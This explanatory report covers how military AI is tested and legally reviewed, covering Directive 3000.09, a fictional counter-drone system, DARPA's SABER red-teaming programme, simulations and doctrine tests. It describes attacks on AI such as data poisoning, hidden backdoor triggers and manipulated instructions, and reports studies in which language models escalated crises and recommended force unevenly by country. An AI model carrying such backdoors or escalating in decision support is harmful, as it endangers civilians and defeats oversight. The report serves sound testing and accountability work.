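# Testing and legally reviewing military AI without publishing operational detail

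## What is being checked, and why is ordinary weapons testing not enough?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, recommend targets, draft plans and, in some weapons, select and attack targets without a person pressing a trigger. Before such a system enters service, engineers test whether it works and is safe. If it is a weapon, many states also have lawyers determine whether its use would break the law. The Pentagon alone has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a news report on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog.

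### Three kinds of system

Which checks a project needs depends largely on how directly its software is involved in the use of force. Autonomous weapon systems are the most directly involved. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive is the department's policy on weapons with autonomous functions, and it sets out who must test, legally review and approve them. It also requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

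Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Picking out a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as selecting a target, but approving all tanks of a certain model does not. A weapon that selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it is still an autonomous weapon, of the "operator-supervised" kind.

Other governments may not share these definitions. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes similar confusion within the American debate. The American text may also be out of date. In June 2026 the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the department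 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the update has appeared. Almost two weeks after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version.

A decision-support system informs or recommends a military decision that a person then makes. It might rank the vehicles in a video feed by how likely each is to be a rocket launcher. Directive 3000.09 does not cover systems that are not weapons, so such software can fall outside its rules even when its output leads to a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing that gap by treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The gap may matter more in future. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military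 Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions.

At a September congressional hearing covered by Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate human control. The person pressing it may not have the time or information to disagree.

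General-purpose language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and write prose or computer code on request, are the systems least directly involved in firing weapons. The White House wants national-security staff to have the most advanced of these models "without delay". Developers built them mostly for the general public, so testers often have no military requirement to test them against. Programming is one staff use with published rules. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under guidance that took effect in September 2026, Pentagon developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, get human approval for AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, and keep a record of the models and versions they used.

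The same product can move between categories. A language model that summarises weather reports is an office tool, but it becomes a decision-support system when an intelligence officer asks it which of six buildings is the enemy's command post. Tests of its weather summaries provide little evidence of how well it can identify a command post.

### A fictional counter-drone system

Hedgerow is a fictional system that defends an air base against small drones, and all figures given for it are invented. Its radar and cameras detect objects in the air, and a learned classifier labels each one as a drone, a bird, a crewed aircraft or unknown. Normally, Hedgerow launches an interceptor only after an operator has looked at the object and approved the launch. The base commander can also switch on an automatic mode, meant for attacks with too many drones for a crew to review one at a time. In that mode,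 Hedgerow engages anything inside a set zone that it classifies as a drone, without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can stop it. A town begins 2 kilometres from the base's fence, and light aircraft use an airstrip nearby.

Under Directive 3000.09, Hedgerow is semi-autonomous in its normal mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in its automatic mode. Three senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. Hedgerow would probably qualify for this exemption, but it would still need testing and a legal review.

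Counter-drone programmes are under orders to move fast. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the reviewers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a follow-up dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction".

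### Why learned software is hard to test

In ordinary weapons testing, designers specify a list of performance figures, and testers measure whether the finished weapon meets them. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes these figures as well defined and largely static. Hardware testers can also use physics to predict performance between the conditions they test. If a shell flies accurately at 10 degrees and at 30, an engineer has good reason to expect the same at 20.

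A learned classifier offers much less to lean on. Its developers feed a program labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down a rule for what a drone looks like, so no tester can read the rule and check it. It is tempting to conclude that such software is unpredictable because it behaves at random or keeps learning in the field. The National Academies committee thought otherwise: most models do not learn once fielded, and most are deterministic, meaning that the same input yields the same output. (The committee was writing in 2023, and the first of those observations may age faster than the second.)

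Sensors pick up noise and drop data, and theorists have a poor understanding of how learned models behave when that happens. The models can fail abruptly and in ways that are hard to foresee, which engineers call brittleness. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, said at the September hearing that a relatively small change in the input can produce a substantially different output, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how the system arrived at it, Military Times reported.

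Suppose Hedgerow classifies 300 objects in trials without a mistake. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that Hedgerow errs on no more than about one object in a hundred. But the calculation assumes that each trial is independent and that the objects Hedgerow meets in service come from the same mix of weather, backgrounds and drone types as those in the trials. If all 300 trials took place in summer over dry ground, testers could not reliably infer the error rate in snow, because there is no physics of drone recognition from which to extrapolate. An approval therefore needs an operating envelope, which sets out the places, conditions, targets and settings for which a force has tested and approved the system.

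Earlier test results may not hold after an update. When developers retrain a classifier on new pictures, any of its internal numbers can shift, and a version that recognises one drone better may recognise another worse. The National Academies committee heard that performance could change significantly with every update to a fielded model. It wrote that testers need to run regression tests after retraining, which repeat earlier trials to catch anything the change has broken. This makes Hegseth's "material change" rule awkward to apply, because somebody has to decide whether a retrained classifier differs materially from the old one, and finding out may take much of the testing that the rule was supposed to avoid.

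Enemies have always used countermeasures against weapons, and Directive 3000.09 lists jamming, decoys and cyber-attacks among the causes of failure. Software that learns from data can also be attacked through that data. The National Academies committee warned that poisoned data, which somebody has tampered with to spoil what a model learns, could significantly reduce performance, and that undetected tampering would be especially damaging. An adversary also undermines the arithmetic above, because ordinary trials sample the conditions that testers expect, while an attacker searches for the rare condition in which the system fails. A system with an error rate of 1 per cent in trials may therefore fail far more often against an attacker who can create the conditions that cause those errors.

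Spring and Bawa, however, argue in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, that AI requires some adaptation of established software testing but nothing drastically different, because conventional software has the same troubles. In the 1980s, a timing flaw in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths, and such flaws are hard to reproduce. Car-braking software has to cope with slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians. Attackers have gained control of a web server by changing a few bytes of an input.

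They argue persuasively that planning, independent testing and retesting after changes all carry over, and a force would be foolish to discard forty years of practice. Their examples are less convincing on what to test against, which was the Academies' committee's worry. An engineer could, with effort, find and correct the Therac-25's mistake in the code. When Hedgerow labels a light aircraft as a drone, there may be no faulty line to find, and no specification complete enough to show in advance that the error was possible.

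### Four further checks

In test and evaluation, testers run planned trials of a system and judge from them whether it works, is safe and suits its use. Trials on a range remain the core of this process. They mostly measure what the White House memorandum defines as reliability, which is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. The memorandum treats robustness and controllability as separate properties, and testing them requires other methods. Robustness is maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

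A red team acts as an adversary or sceptic to find failures the developers did not look for. Range trials estimate how often Hedgerow fails in conditions the testers chose, while the red team tests whether someone could deliberately make it fail. Spring and Bawa use the term more narrowly, for third-party safety and security evaluation.

Simulation replaces some or all of the real setting with a computer model, which testers can run thousands of times. They can use it to study situations too expensive or dangerous to stage, such as forty drones arriving while a passenger aircraft is on its approach. They can also rerun a scenario under different orders or rules of engagement, known as doctrine variants, to see which behaviours change. The results apply to real use only to the extent that the model resembles the real setting.

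A fail-safe is a design feature that brings a system to a less dangerous state when something goes wrong. In a fail-safe drill, testers introduce a fault on purpose to see whether the machine and its crew reach that state in time. For example, they might disable Hedgerow's cameras in automatic mode to check whether it stops launching and whether the operator notices. A red team may discover that the cameras can fail, but testers need the drill to learn whether the people on shift could contain the result.

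In a legal review, a state formally determines whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to conduct these reviews. The United States is not a party but requires reviews under its own directives. Trials can supply facts for a review but cannot replace it, because a weapon can work well and still be unlawful, as a laser designed to blind soldiers permanently is.

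### Three legal principles

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. Three of its principles apply most directly to a system like Hedgerow.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell fighters from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. If a farmer's crop-survey drone strays towards the base and the operator recognises it as such, the operator may not attack it as though it were an enemy drone. Hedgerow's classifier can label an object a "drone", but that label does not establish whether the object is a military objective, as distinction requires.

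The principle of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose an enemy drone is photographing the base from above a crowded market. If shooting it down would probably kill several shoppers and only deny the enemy a few pictures, the crew must not fire. The assessment would be different for an armed drone heading for the base's barracks, because stopping it would bring a greater military advantage.

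Precautions in attack are the steps that people planning or carrying out an attack must take, so far as feasible, to verify the target and avoid or reduce civilian harm. If the drone will be past the town in five seconds and the base can safely wait, the operator should wait to fire. In automatic mode nobody makes that choice for each shot, so people have to make it beforehand by setting the zone and the hours in which they allow the mode. To do this sensibly, they need to know how the system errs, which they learn through testing.

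### Evidence for outsiders

People outside the chain of command have good reason to ask whether the checks are sound. Legislators pay for Hedgerow, allies may host it, and the townspeople live under its interceptors. With a full table of its errors, broken down by weather, time of day and type of object, the townspeople could see how often Hedgerow mistakes a light aircraft for a drone, but an enemy could also see where the defence is weakest.

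The Pentagon has tended to stay silent. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the Directive 3000.09 review of any particular weapon. The revised targeting doctrine is unclassified, NDTV reported, but the Pentagon does not release it. Silence protects the weak points, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a force tested hard and is guarding the results or barely tested at all.

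A force could disclose some of the evidence without revealing secrets. For example, it could say who ran a trial, whether they were independent of the developer, and whether a failure led to a change, without describing the failure. It is harder to decide what to withhold, because even a condition of use, meaning a limit attached to an approval, can reveal sensitive information. A condition such as "not for use in snow" would be useful to both the town and the enemy.

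## How does a red team test a military AI system?

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. By the 1980s, the National Security Agency was using independent evaluators to imitate attackers against classified computer systems.

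Military red teams were late to start testing AI. In SIGNAL Media's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, then at the Army Cyber Institute, said that the office that normally does the Army's red teaming had never done it "from a counter-AI perspective". He thought the necessary skills and tools might take another couple of years to develop. Bastian went on to run SABER, the Pentagon's main attempt to supply them, at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Much of the public information about red-teaming AI weapons comes from SABER's documents.

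### What an attack can damage

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study described earlier, says testers should attack an AI system's availability, integrity and confidentiality. A system is available if it responds when the crew needs it. It has integrity if nobody has tampered with its data, software or answers, and it is confidential if outsiders cannot learn how the model works or what data it was trained on.

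Corrupted training data damages the integrity of the model itself, and every copy has the fault until somebody finds it and retrains the model. Deceptive inputs cause individual wrong answers without changing the model, but enough wrong answers will make a crew switch the system off, which damages availability. Model theft damages confidentiality. It may cause no immediate failure, but the thief can study the copy to find its weaknesses. Manipulated instructions are mainly a problem for language models, which take instructions in ordinary text. They damage the user's control because the system starts to follow somebody else's instructions. Hedgerow, the fictional counter-drone system, takes no written instructions, so its red team can leave out this class of attack.

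The National Academies committee also warned against focusing too much on new threats. Any system that contains AI still faces traditional cyber threats, which the committee thought often outweigh the new ones. A red team that studies only the classifier may miss conventional vulnerabilities that are easier to exploit.

### Before the first attempt

A red team attacks its own side's equipment, so it needs permission with clear limits. For Hedgerow, the programme manager and the base commander would sign an order that names the range, the dates, the people who can halt the exercise and the parts of the system that are out of bounds. They would forbid live interceptors while the airstrip is open.

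The rules also determine what counts as a finding. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation that invited companies to join the programme, restricts the team to effects on the AI. For example, the team may disrupt a vehicle's steering through its AI but not directly. The restriction makes sense for research, since most ways to stop a vehicle reveal nothing about its software. But a real enemy would not follow this restriction, so an AI red team's report covers only part of the danger.

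The next step is the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. Hedgerow needs at least two. In one, the attacker wants armed drones to reach the barracks and succeeds if Hedgerow fails to fire. In the other, the attacker wants to disgrace the base by getting Hedgerow to shoot down a civilian aircraft. A team given only the first could spend a month on the range without asking whether an attacker can make Hedgerow fire on civilian aircraft using the airstrip.

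The team also has to decide how much it may know about the system. A white-box team can inspect the whole model, a grey-box team knows part of it, and a black-box team sees only its inputs and outputs. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders, says SABER would try all three and a "hidden-box" level, presumably with less access still. A team with more access finds more weaknesses per day of testing, though restricting access gives a better idea of which ones an enemy could reach. If Hedgerow fails only against a team that holds a full copy of its classifier, guarding copies of the classifier may be a better fix than retraining it.

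Finally, somebody chooses the test article, which is the thing the team will attack. Testers can run a classifier on its own thousands of times at little cost, but that leaves out the radar, the cameras, the launcher and the operator. Testing the whole system costs far more per attempt but shows whether a wrong label leads to a wrong launch. Hedgerow's team would probably start with the classifier, then try its best findings on the complete system with a dummy launcher and an ordinary crew. The software must be the version that the force intends to field, because results from a copy specially tuned by the developer apply only to that copy.

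### Attempts, repairs and retests

A red team can follow the sequence used in ordinary cybersecurity testing. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, lists six phases from Pentagon practice. Testers work out the security requirements, map the places where an attacker could get in, and look for weaknesses together with the developers. They then run an adversarial test while the system is still in development. During operational testing, they run a second cooperative search and a final adversarial assessment. Bastian wrote that for AI, the Pentagon had only rough versions of the first three phases and nothing for the other three. He proposed copying the full sequence.

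The red team works with the system's developers before it acts as an adversary, because this saves time. Developers can point out in an afternoon a doubtful component that an outsider might need weeks to find. The team can then use the adversarial phase to test what only a contest can show, such as whether the crew notices an attack. In each phase, the team runs the scenario first without interference, as a baseline, and then again under attack. It logs all its attempts, including those that fail.

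Suppose Hedgerow's red team makes 40 attempts on the complete system over two weeks, and 8 succeed. (These figures, like all of Hedgerow's, are invented.) In seven, the classifier labels an enemy drone as a bird, and in the eighth it labels a light aircraft as a drone.

A severity rating has to account for the harm, the access and effort an attacker would need, and the chance that the crew would catch the error in time. Testers produced the bird mistake most often, but it is probably less severe than the aircraft mistake. An operator who spots a mislabelled drone can still launch by hand, whereas the crew has only seconds to stop an interceptor already on its way to an occupied aircraft. The rating also depends on the mode. When an operator must look at each object before launch, there is a good chance that they will refuse to launch at the aircraft. In automatic mode nobody has to approve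 the launch, so the same flaw needs a separate rating for each mode.

Retraining can repair some faults, but the National Academies committee described a kind of damage that may go unrepaired because nobody knows it is there. An attacker can corrupt a model so that it behaves normally until a condition the attacker chose appears. The committee judged it "intractable" to test against every possible trigger. It recommended making such tampering difficult and adding monitors that track the model's performance while it runs. Testers would then simulate an attack that makes the model fail and check that the monitors detect the failure. Some repairs don't involve changing software. For example, Hedgerow's owners could forbid automatic mode while the airstrip is open, which would limit the aircraft mistake without fixing its cause.

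Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has introduced no new problem. Without these steps, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". For Hedgerow, a retest would repeat the eight successful attempts and then try new variations on them. If the old attempts fail but a slight variation works, the developers have trained the classifier on those particular examples without fixing the weakness. The retest must also include regression tests, since the changed classifier may mistake real birds for targets and cause the system to fire at them.

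### SABER

The programme grew out of doubts about laboratory results. Researchers had repeatedly shown that they could fool, corrupt or steal AI models, but DARPA noted that in most of this work they controlled the model's inputs perfectly and could see its inner workings. On a battlefield, the light changes, vehicles move, and an attacker must first gain access to the system. DARPA treated the published results as an upper bound on what attacks could achieve, and called it an open question whether they would come near that bound in practice. In the same document, DARPA raised the concern that the laboratory findings may make the military less willing to adopt AI, so learning that the attacks mostly fail in the field would be as useful to the Pentagon as learning that they work.

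DARPA's web page for its SABER programme describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". Bastian attributed this to the Pentagon's lack of adequate tools, tested procedures, a suitable test ground and guidelines for certifying an AI red team. SABER is meant to build one exemplary red team that others can copy.

Three groups take part. Contractors develop methods of attack, and one contractor combines these methods into a single toolkit. Blue teams, which own existing AI systems, lend those systems for testing. A government team plans the exercises, uses the contractors' tools to attack the borrowed systems, and measures the results. This is awkward because the government team judges how well its own attacks went.

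DARPA divided the programme's 24 months into four stages:

| Months | Stage | System under test | What the red team tries to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation | None | Not applicable |
| 5–13 | First exercise | Self-driving ground vehicle | Average speed on the way to a goal |
| 14–22 | Second exercise | Rotary-wing drone | Rate of completed missions, such as reconnaissance or strike |
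| 23–24 | Wrap-up | None | Not applicable |

Each exercise consists of four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first, the government team uses only existing tools, to give a baseline. The contractors' tools are added from the second experiment onward. The vehicle and the drone both use AI that interprets sensor data, and the programme excludes generative models. The two platforms differ in viewpoint, sensors and freedom of movement, so Bastian reasoned that procedures that work on both should carry over to new systems. Two platforms are a small sample from which to generalise, although nobody had any before.

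The programme scores its red team with a formula:

*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance when not attacked, so a vehicle slowed to half its usual speed has a *P* of 0.5. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add to 1, and DARPA can change them between exercises. A team scores highly if it does a lot of damage quickly and cheaply. DARPA wants *R* to rise above the baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

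In an invented example, *a* is 0.5, the other weights are 0.25 each, and the baseline attack has a *P* of 0.5, a *T* of 0.4 and a *C* of 0.6. The sum in brackets is 0.5, and *R* is 2. To reach 2.8, the 40 per cent target, the team could slow the vehicle to about a fifth of its normal speed without changing the attack's time or cost. It could also reach 2.8 by cutting time and cost by 57 per cent, which would not slow the vehicle any further.

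Bastian offered 1/*R* as a stand-in for operational security risk. A low value indicates a high risk, because 1/*R* gets smaller as attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper.

By the end, the contractors should have produced the toolkit and a framework for using it, and the government team should have written up its procedures and lessons, and estimated the risks it found. Bastian also hopes for software that takes a description of an AI system and recommends which tools to use against it. The intended recipients include the Pentagon's operational test office and US Cyber Command.

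That list does not include repair. DARPA told bidders that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities and "not interested in defense". The red team will share feedback with the blue teams, but strengthening their systems is out of scope. Headlines such as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) can suggest otherwise. SABER covers only the attempts and their measurement, and the systems' owners will be responsible for fixing what it finds.

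DARPA planned to start the programme in early November 2025, but the contracts date from February 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official award notice, records an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in a database of government contracts, lists an award to Lockheed Martin worth up to $4.7 million, which drew 51 bids and runs until 31 January 2028. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

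If the 24 months began on 1 February 2026, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and two of its four experiments should have taken place by early October. No results appear to be public, but this is weak evidence of anything because DARPA must approve every publication from the programme in advance.

### The medical chatbot pilot

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office tried a very different kind of red team with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit. Their Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program recruited more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts to probe three language models (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, Healthcare IT News). They tested two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot.

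The Pentagon announced in January 2025 that the testers had found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. Fox gives no breakdown by model, use or severity, so the total could consist mostly of clumsy wording or include hundreds of dangerous errors. The office planned to turn the results into datasets for testing later models. Such a dataset makes retesting easier, but it can only catch failures that somebody has already found, and a developer who sees it can train a model to pass.

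Fox describes the participants in the crowdsourced pilot as the department's own providers and analysts, so it was not open to everyone, but it still drew on a far wider group than SABER can. DARPA requires a SECRET clearance or higher for its exercises. When a bidder asked about using a distributed crowd, the agency answered that on-site work would make that "tough".

Each way of recruiting suits the system being tested. A doctor can recognise a bad summary of a patient's notes without knowing how the model works, and 200 doctors will bring a wider range of habits and specialities than a small team could. But few of them could tell whether a drone's vision system had been corrupted. A closed team can handle classified equipment and spend months on one weakness, though its members may share the same training and blind spots. Hedgerow could use both kinds of tester. Its classifier needs cleared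 specialists, while air-traffic controllers and pilots from the airstrip could test the warnings and procedures on a mock-up that contains nothing secret.

### Why successes do not give a failure rate

A hospital cannot estimate how often a chatbot would mislead its staff from the 800 findings alone. It would also need the number of conversations, and those conversations would have to resemble a normal working day, but the participants were deliberately looking for flaws. Several may also have reported the same flaw separately.

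Hedgerow's 8 successes in 40 attempts can be expressed as a rate, but that rate may depend on what the team learned during the test. Suppose one success came in the first 20 attempts and seven in the last 20, because the team found a weakness in the first week and spent the second exploiting it. The success rate would have risen from 5 per cent to 35 per cent with no change to the software. With another month, the team might have pushed the rate to 80 per cent, or lowered it by spending the time on a harder question. DARPA expects this kind of learning in SABER, where it has set a target for its team's score to rise by 40 per cent over nine months of attacks on the same type of vehicle.

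Nor do the red team's eight successes contradict Hedgerow's 300 faultless range trials, because the red team went looking for conditions that those trials did not sample. How often Hedgerow would fail in a war depends partly on how often a capable enemy tries, which no range can measure. (Estimating failure rates from representative trials is a separate job, and a later section takes it up.)

A successful red-team attack shows that an attacker with a certain level of access, time and money could make the system fail. If the team ran the same scenario with and without the attack, it can also report how much performance fell. A lack of successes is harder to interpret. The system may be robust, or the team may have been inexperienced, short of time or bound by tight rules, so a report of "no successful attacks" means little unless it also says who tried and for how long.

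### The model, the crew and the organisation

Majumdar and colleagues believe that AI red teaming has lost most of its original purpose. Military red teams questioned whole plans, including the assumptions of the people who wrote them, while AI companies mostly look for flaws in finished models. Majumdar and colleagues propose keeping that work as "micro-level" red teaming and adding a "macro-level" kind that follows a system from conception through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. A macro-level team would first ask whether the problem needs AI at all. It would include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field of use alongside engineers, and would examine incentives and management as well as software.

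Their criticism is aimed at generative AI, and the charge of looking only at models does not fit SABER well. Bastian himself made the same complaint in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, saying that testing had been "overly focused on the model" when the surroundings, sensors, data and communication links could all be points of weakness. SABER's exercises cover all of these outdoors, on working vehicles. They also consider people, at least to a limited extent. DARPA told bidders that it would judge the red team partly by its effect on "decisions made by a human on-the-loop", meaning a person who supervises the machine and can step in.

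The rest of the criticism does apply to SABER. Its team receives systems after somebody has decided to build them, which is too late to ask whether they should exist. Average speed and completed missions measure how a machine performs, so they would not show that a unit had trained its operators badly or that its officers had reason to keep quiet about a fault.

This narrowness is defensible because it gives measurable results. A programme with a few contracts of about $4 million each can measure a vehicle's speed in four experiments and a drone's completed missions in four more, then compare the results within each set. Nobody has a comparable scale for an organisation's candour. The case for the wider method rests on history and on experience in cybersecurity, and nobody seems to have had a narrow team and a broad one test the same military system to see which found more problems that mattered.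 The wider method also need not take money from range tests, because discussing who may switch on Hedgerow's automatic mode requires only a meeting room, not the vehicles, instruments and cleared staff needed for a week on a range.

The red team would ask how staff at the base learn that a light aircraft is leaving ahead of schedule, and who tells the operator if the news comes during a shift change. It would ask whether an operator still checks the classifier's labels closely after seeing it get 500 right. It would also ask what happens to an officer who finds a serious flaw the week before delivery, now that Hegseth has told officials to record delays in approving counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction".

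## What can simulations and changes of doctrine reveal?

After a meeting has established who is supposed to warn the operator about an early flight, it still takes a test to find out whether an operator with thirty drones on the screen acts on the warning. No commander would stage that attack for real beside a town, so testers simulate it. Simulations range from a program on one computer to soldiers manoeuvring in open country. As real elements replace modelled ones, simulations cost more, so testers can repeat them less often.

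### From software to live exercises

The lowest rung is testing entirely in software. A program generates drones, birds and aircraft, works out what the radar and cameras would detect, and feeds the result to a copy of Hedgerow's classifier. Testers could run 10,000 attacks overnight, in any mix of fog, dusk and crowded sky. This is the cheapest way to find the conditions in which performance drops and to compare two versions of the software. But the program contains only what its programmers thought to include. If they forgot the glare from a wet runway, no number of runs will reveal that glare confuses the cameras.

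In the next stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, testers connect the real computers, radar electronics and launch controls to the simulated sky. This can expose timing and wiring faults. A classifier that answers in a fifth of a second on a laboratory machine may take two seconds on the computer in the base's control cabin, and a message to the launcher may arrive too late to be useful. Because the signals still come from a model, the test provides no new information about snow.

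In tests with a crew in the loop, trained operators fight the simulated attack from working consoles. This lets testers measure how long people take to notice a wrong label, and whether they approve whatever the machine recommends. Testers can't easily reproduce the boredom of a crew on the base, which may watch an empty sky for months, because a crew that has come in for a test expects an attack within the hour.

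Live exercises are the most realistic tests, with real aircraft, weather and radio interference, and an opponent who adapts. The Washington Times (2026) described one that the US Army planned for May 2026 in Colorado to test its new command-and-control system. Units would fight each other using electronic warfare and cyber-attacks, and soldiers would run the system largely on their own. Live exercises can reveal problems that no programmer anticipated, but they are a poor way to measure how often those problems occur, because a force can repeat an exercise only a few times and safety rules exclude the most dangerous situations.

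Testers can use live exercises to check their simulations. Before an exercise, Hedgerow's team would write down what the simulation predicts for that day's weather and drones, then compare the predictions with the results. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the simulation predicted the crew would approve a launch within 4 seconds, and in the field they took 9. The team would then need to rerun every simulation that depended on the crew's speed. Even a simulator that correctly predicts the results on ten clear days may be wrong about fog. And if the programmers adjust the simulator until it fits one exercise, they need another exercise to check the adjustment.

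### Changing one instruction

A doctrine-variant test shows how a system's behaviour depends on its orders. Testers keep the system and the scenario fixed, change one instruction, run the scenario many times with each version of the instruction, and compare the results. If they also updated the software or moved the scenario to another base, they could not tell which change had caused a difference in the results.

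Suppose the base commander wants to loosen Hedgerow's rules of engagement, the orders that state when the crew may use force. Hedgerow takes no written instructions, so the testers enter each rule as a setting. Under the narrow rule, the system recommends a launch only against objects that it labels as drones and that are heading for the base. Under the broad rule, it recommends a launch against any object in the zone that it labels as a drone, whatever its heading.

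The testers write four difficult scenarios, one of which includes a farmer's drone surveying crops in a nearby field. They run each scenario 50 times under each rule, which gives 200 runs per rule. Under both rules, a run counts as improper if Hedgerow recommends a launch against anything the script defines as civilian. If the testers instead judged each run by the rule in force, the broad rule would look better simply because it forbids less.

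Under the narrow rule 12 runs are improper, or 6 per cent, and under the broad rule 36 are, or 18 per cent. The difference is 12 percentage points. Its 95 per cent interval, a range built by a method that captures the true difference in 95 of 100 repeated experiments, is

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/200) = 0.12 ± 0.063

or about 6 to 18 points. Chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for a gap of that size.

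The formula assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. Hedgerow's classifier is deterministic, so replaying the same recording 50 times would give the same answer 50 times. The simulator therefore has to generate new sensor noise, lighting and flight paths for every run.

The assumption can also fail because runs of the same scenario resemble each other. Suppose the narrow rule produced 3 improper runs in each scenario, while the broad rule produced 24 in the crop-survey scenario and 5, 4 and 3 in the others. The increases would be 42, 4, 2 and 0 points, which still average 12, but nearly all of the effect comes from the crop-survey scenario. If the testers want to predict what will happen in a fifth scenario, they have four observations rather than 400, and the interval calculated from those four extends from about −20 to 44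 points. They can be confident that the broad rule leads to more improper runs across the scenarios they wrote. To make a claim about the base in general, they should write more scenarios, because extra runs of the old ones would barely help.

Retraining the classifier would not fix the problem, because in the crop-survey scenario it correctly labelled the drone and the rule then recommended a launch. The commander could keep the narrow rule or forbid the broad one while farmers are flying drones. Before choosing, the commander would also want to know how many armed drones each rule let through, because a rule that never recommended a launch would make no improper recommendations.

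### Crises played by language models

Language models follow instructions written in ordinary text, so a researcher can change a simulated government's policy by editing a sentence and then rerun the crisis thousands of times. Early experiments drew attention because the models tended to escalate. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found little de-escalation even in neutral scenarios, except from GPT-4. They suggested, but did not test, that the models had learned this from international relations scholarship, which is mostly about how nations escalate. Max Lamparth and colleagues found the same year that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times.

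CSIS and the company Scale AI then built a test that others could repeat on each new model. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios that experts wrote with blanks for the countries' names. Filling in the blanks produced 66,473 questions, which seven models answered by choosing from two or three courses of action. When the choice was between force and no force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Some scenarios suit only certain countries, so the team repeated the analysis with only the scenarios that all five countries shared, and the pattern largely held.

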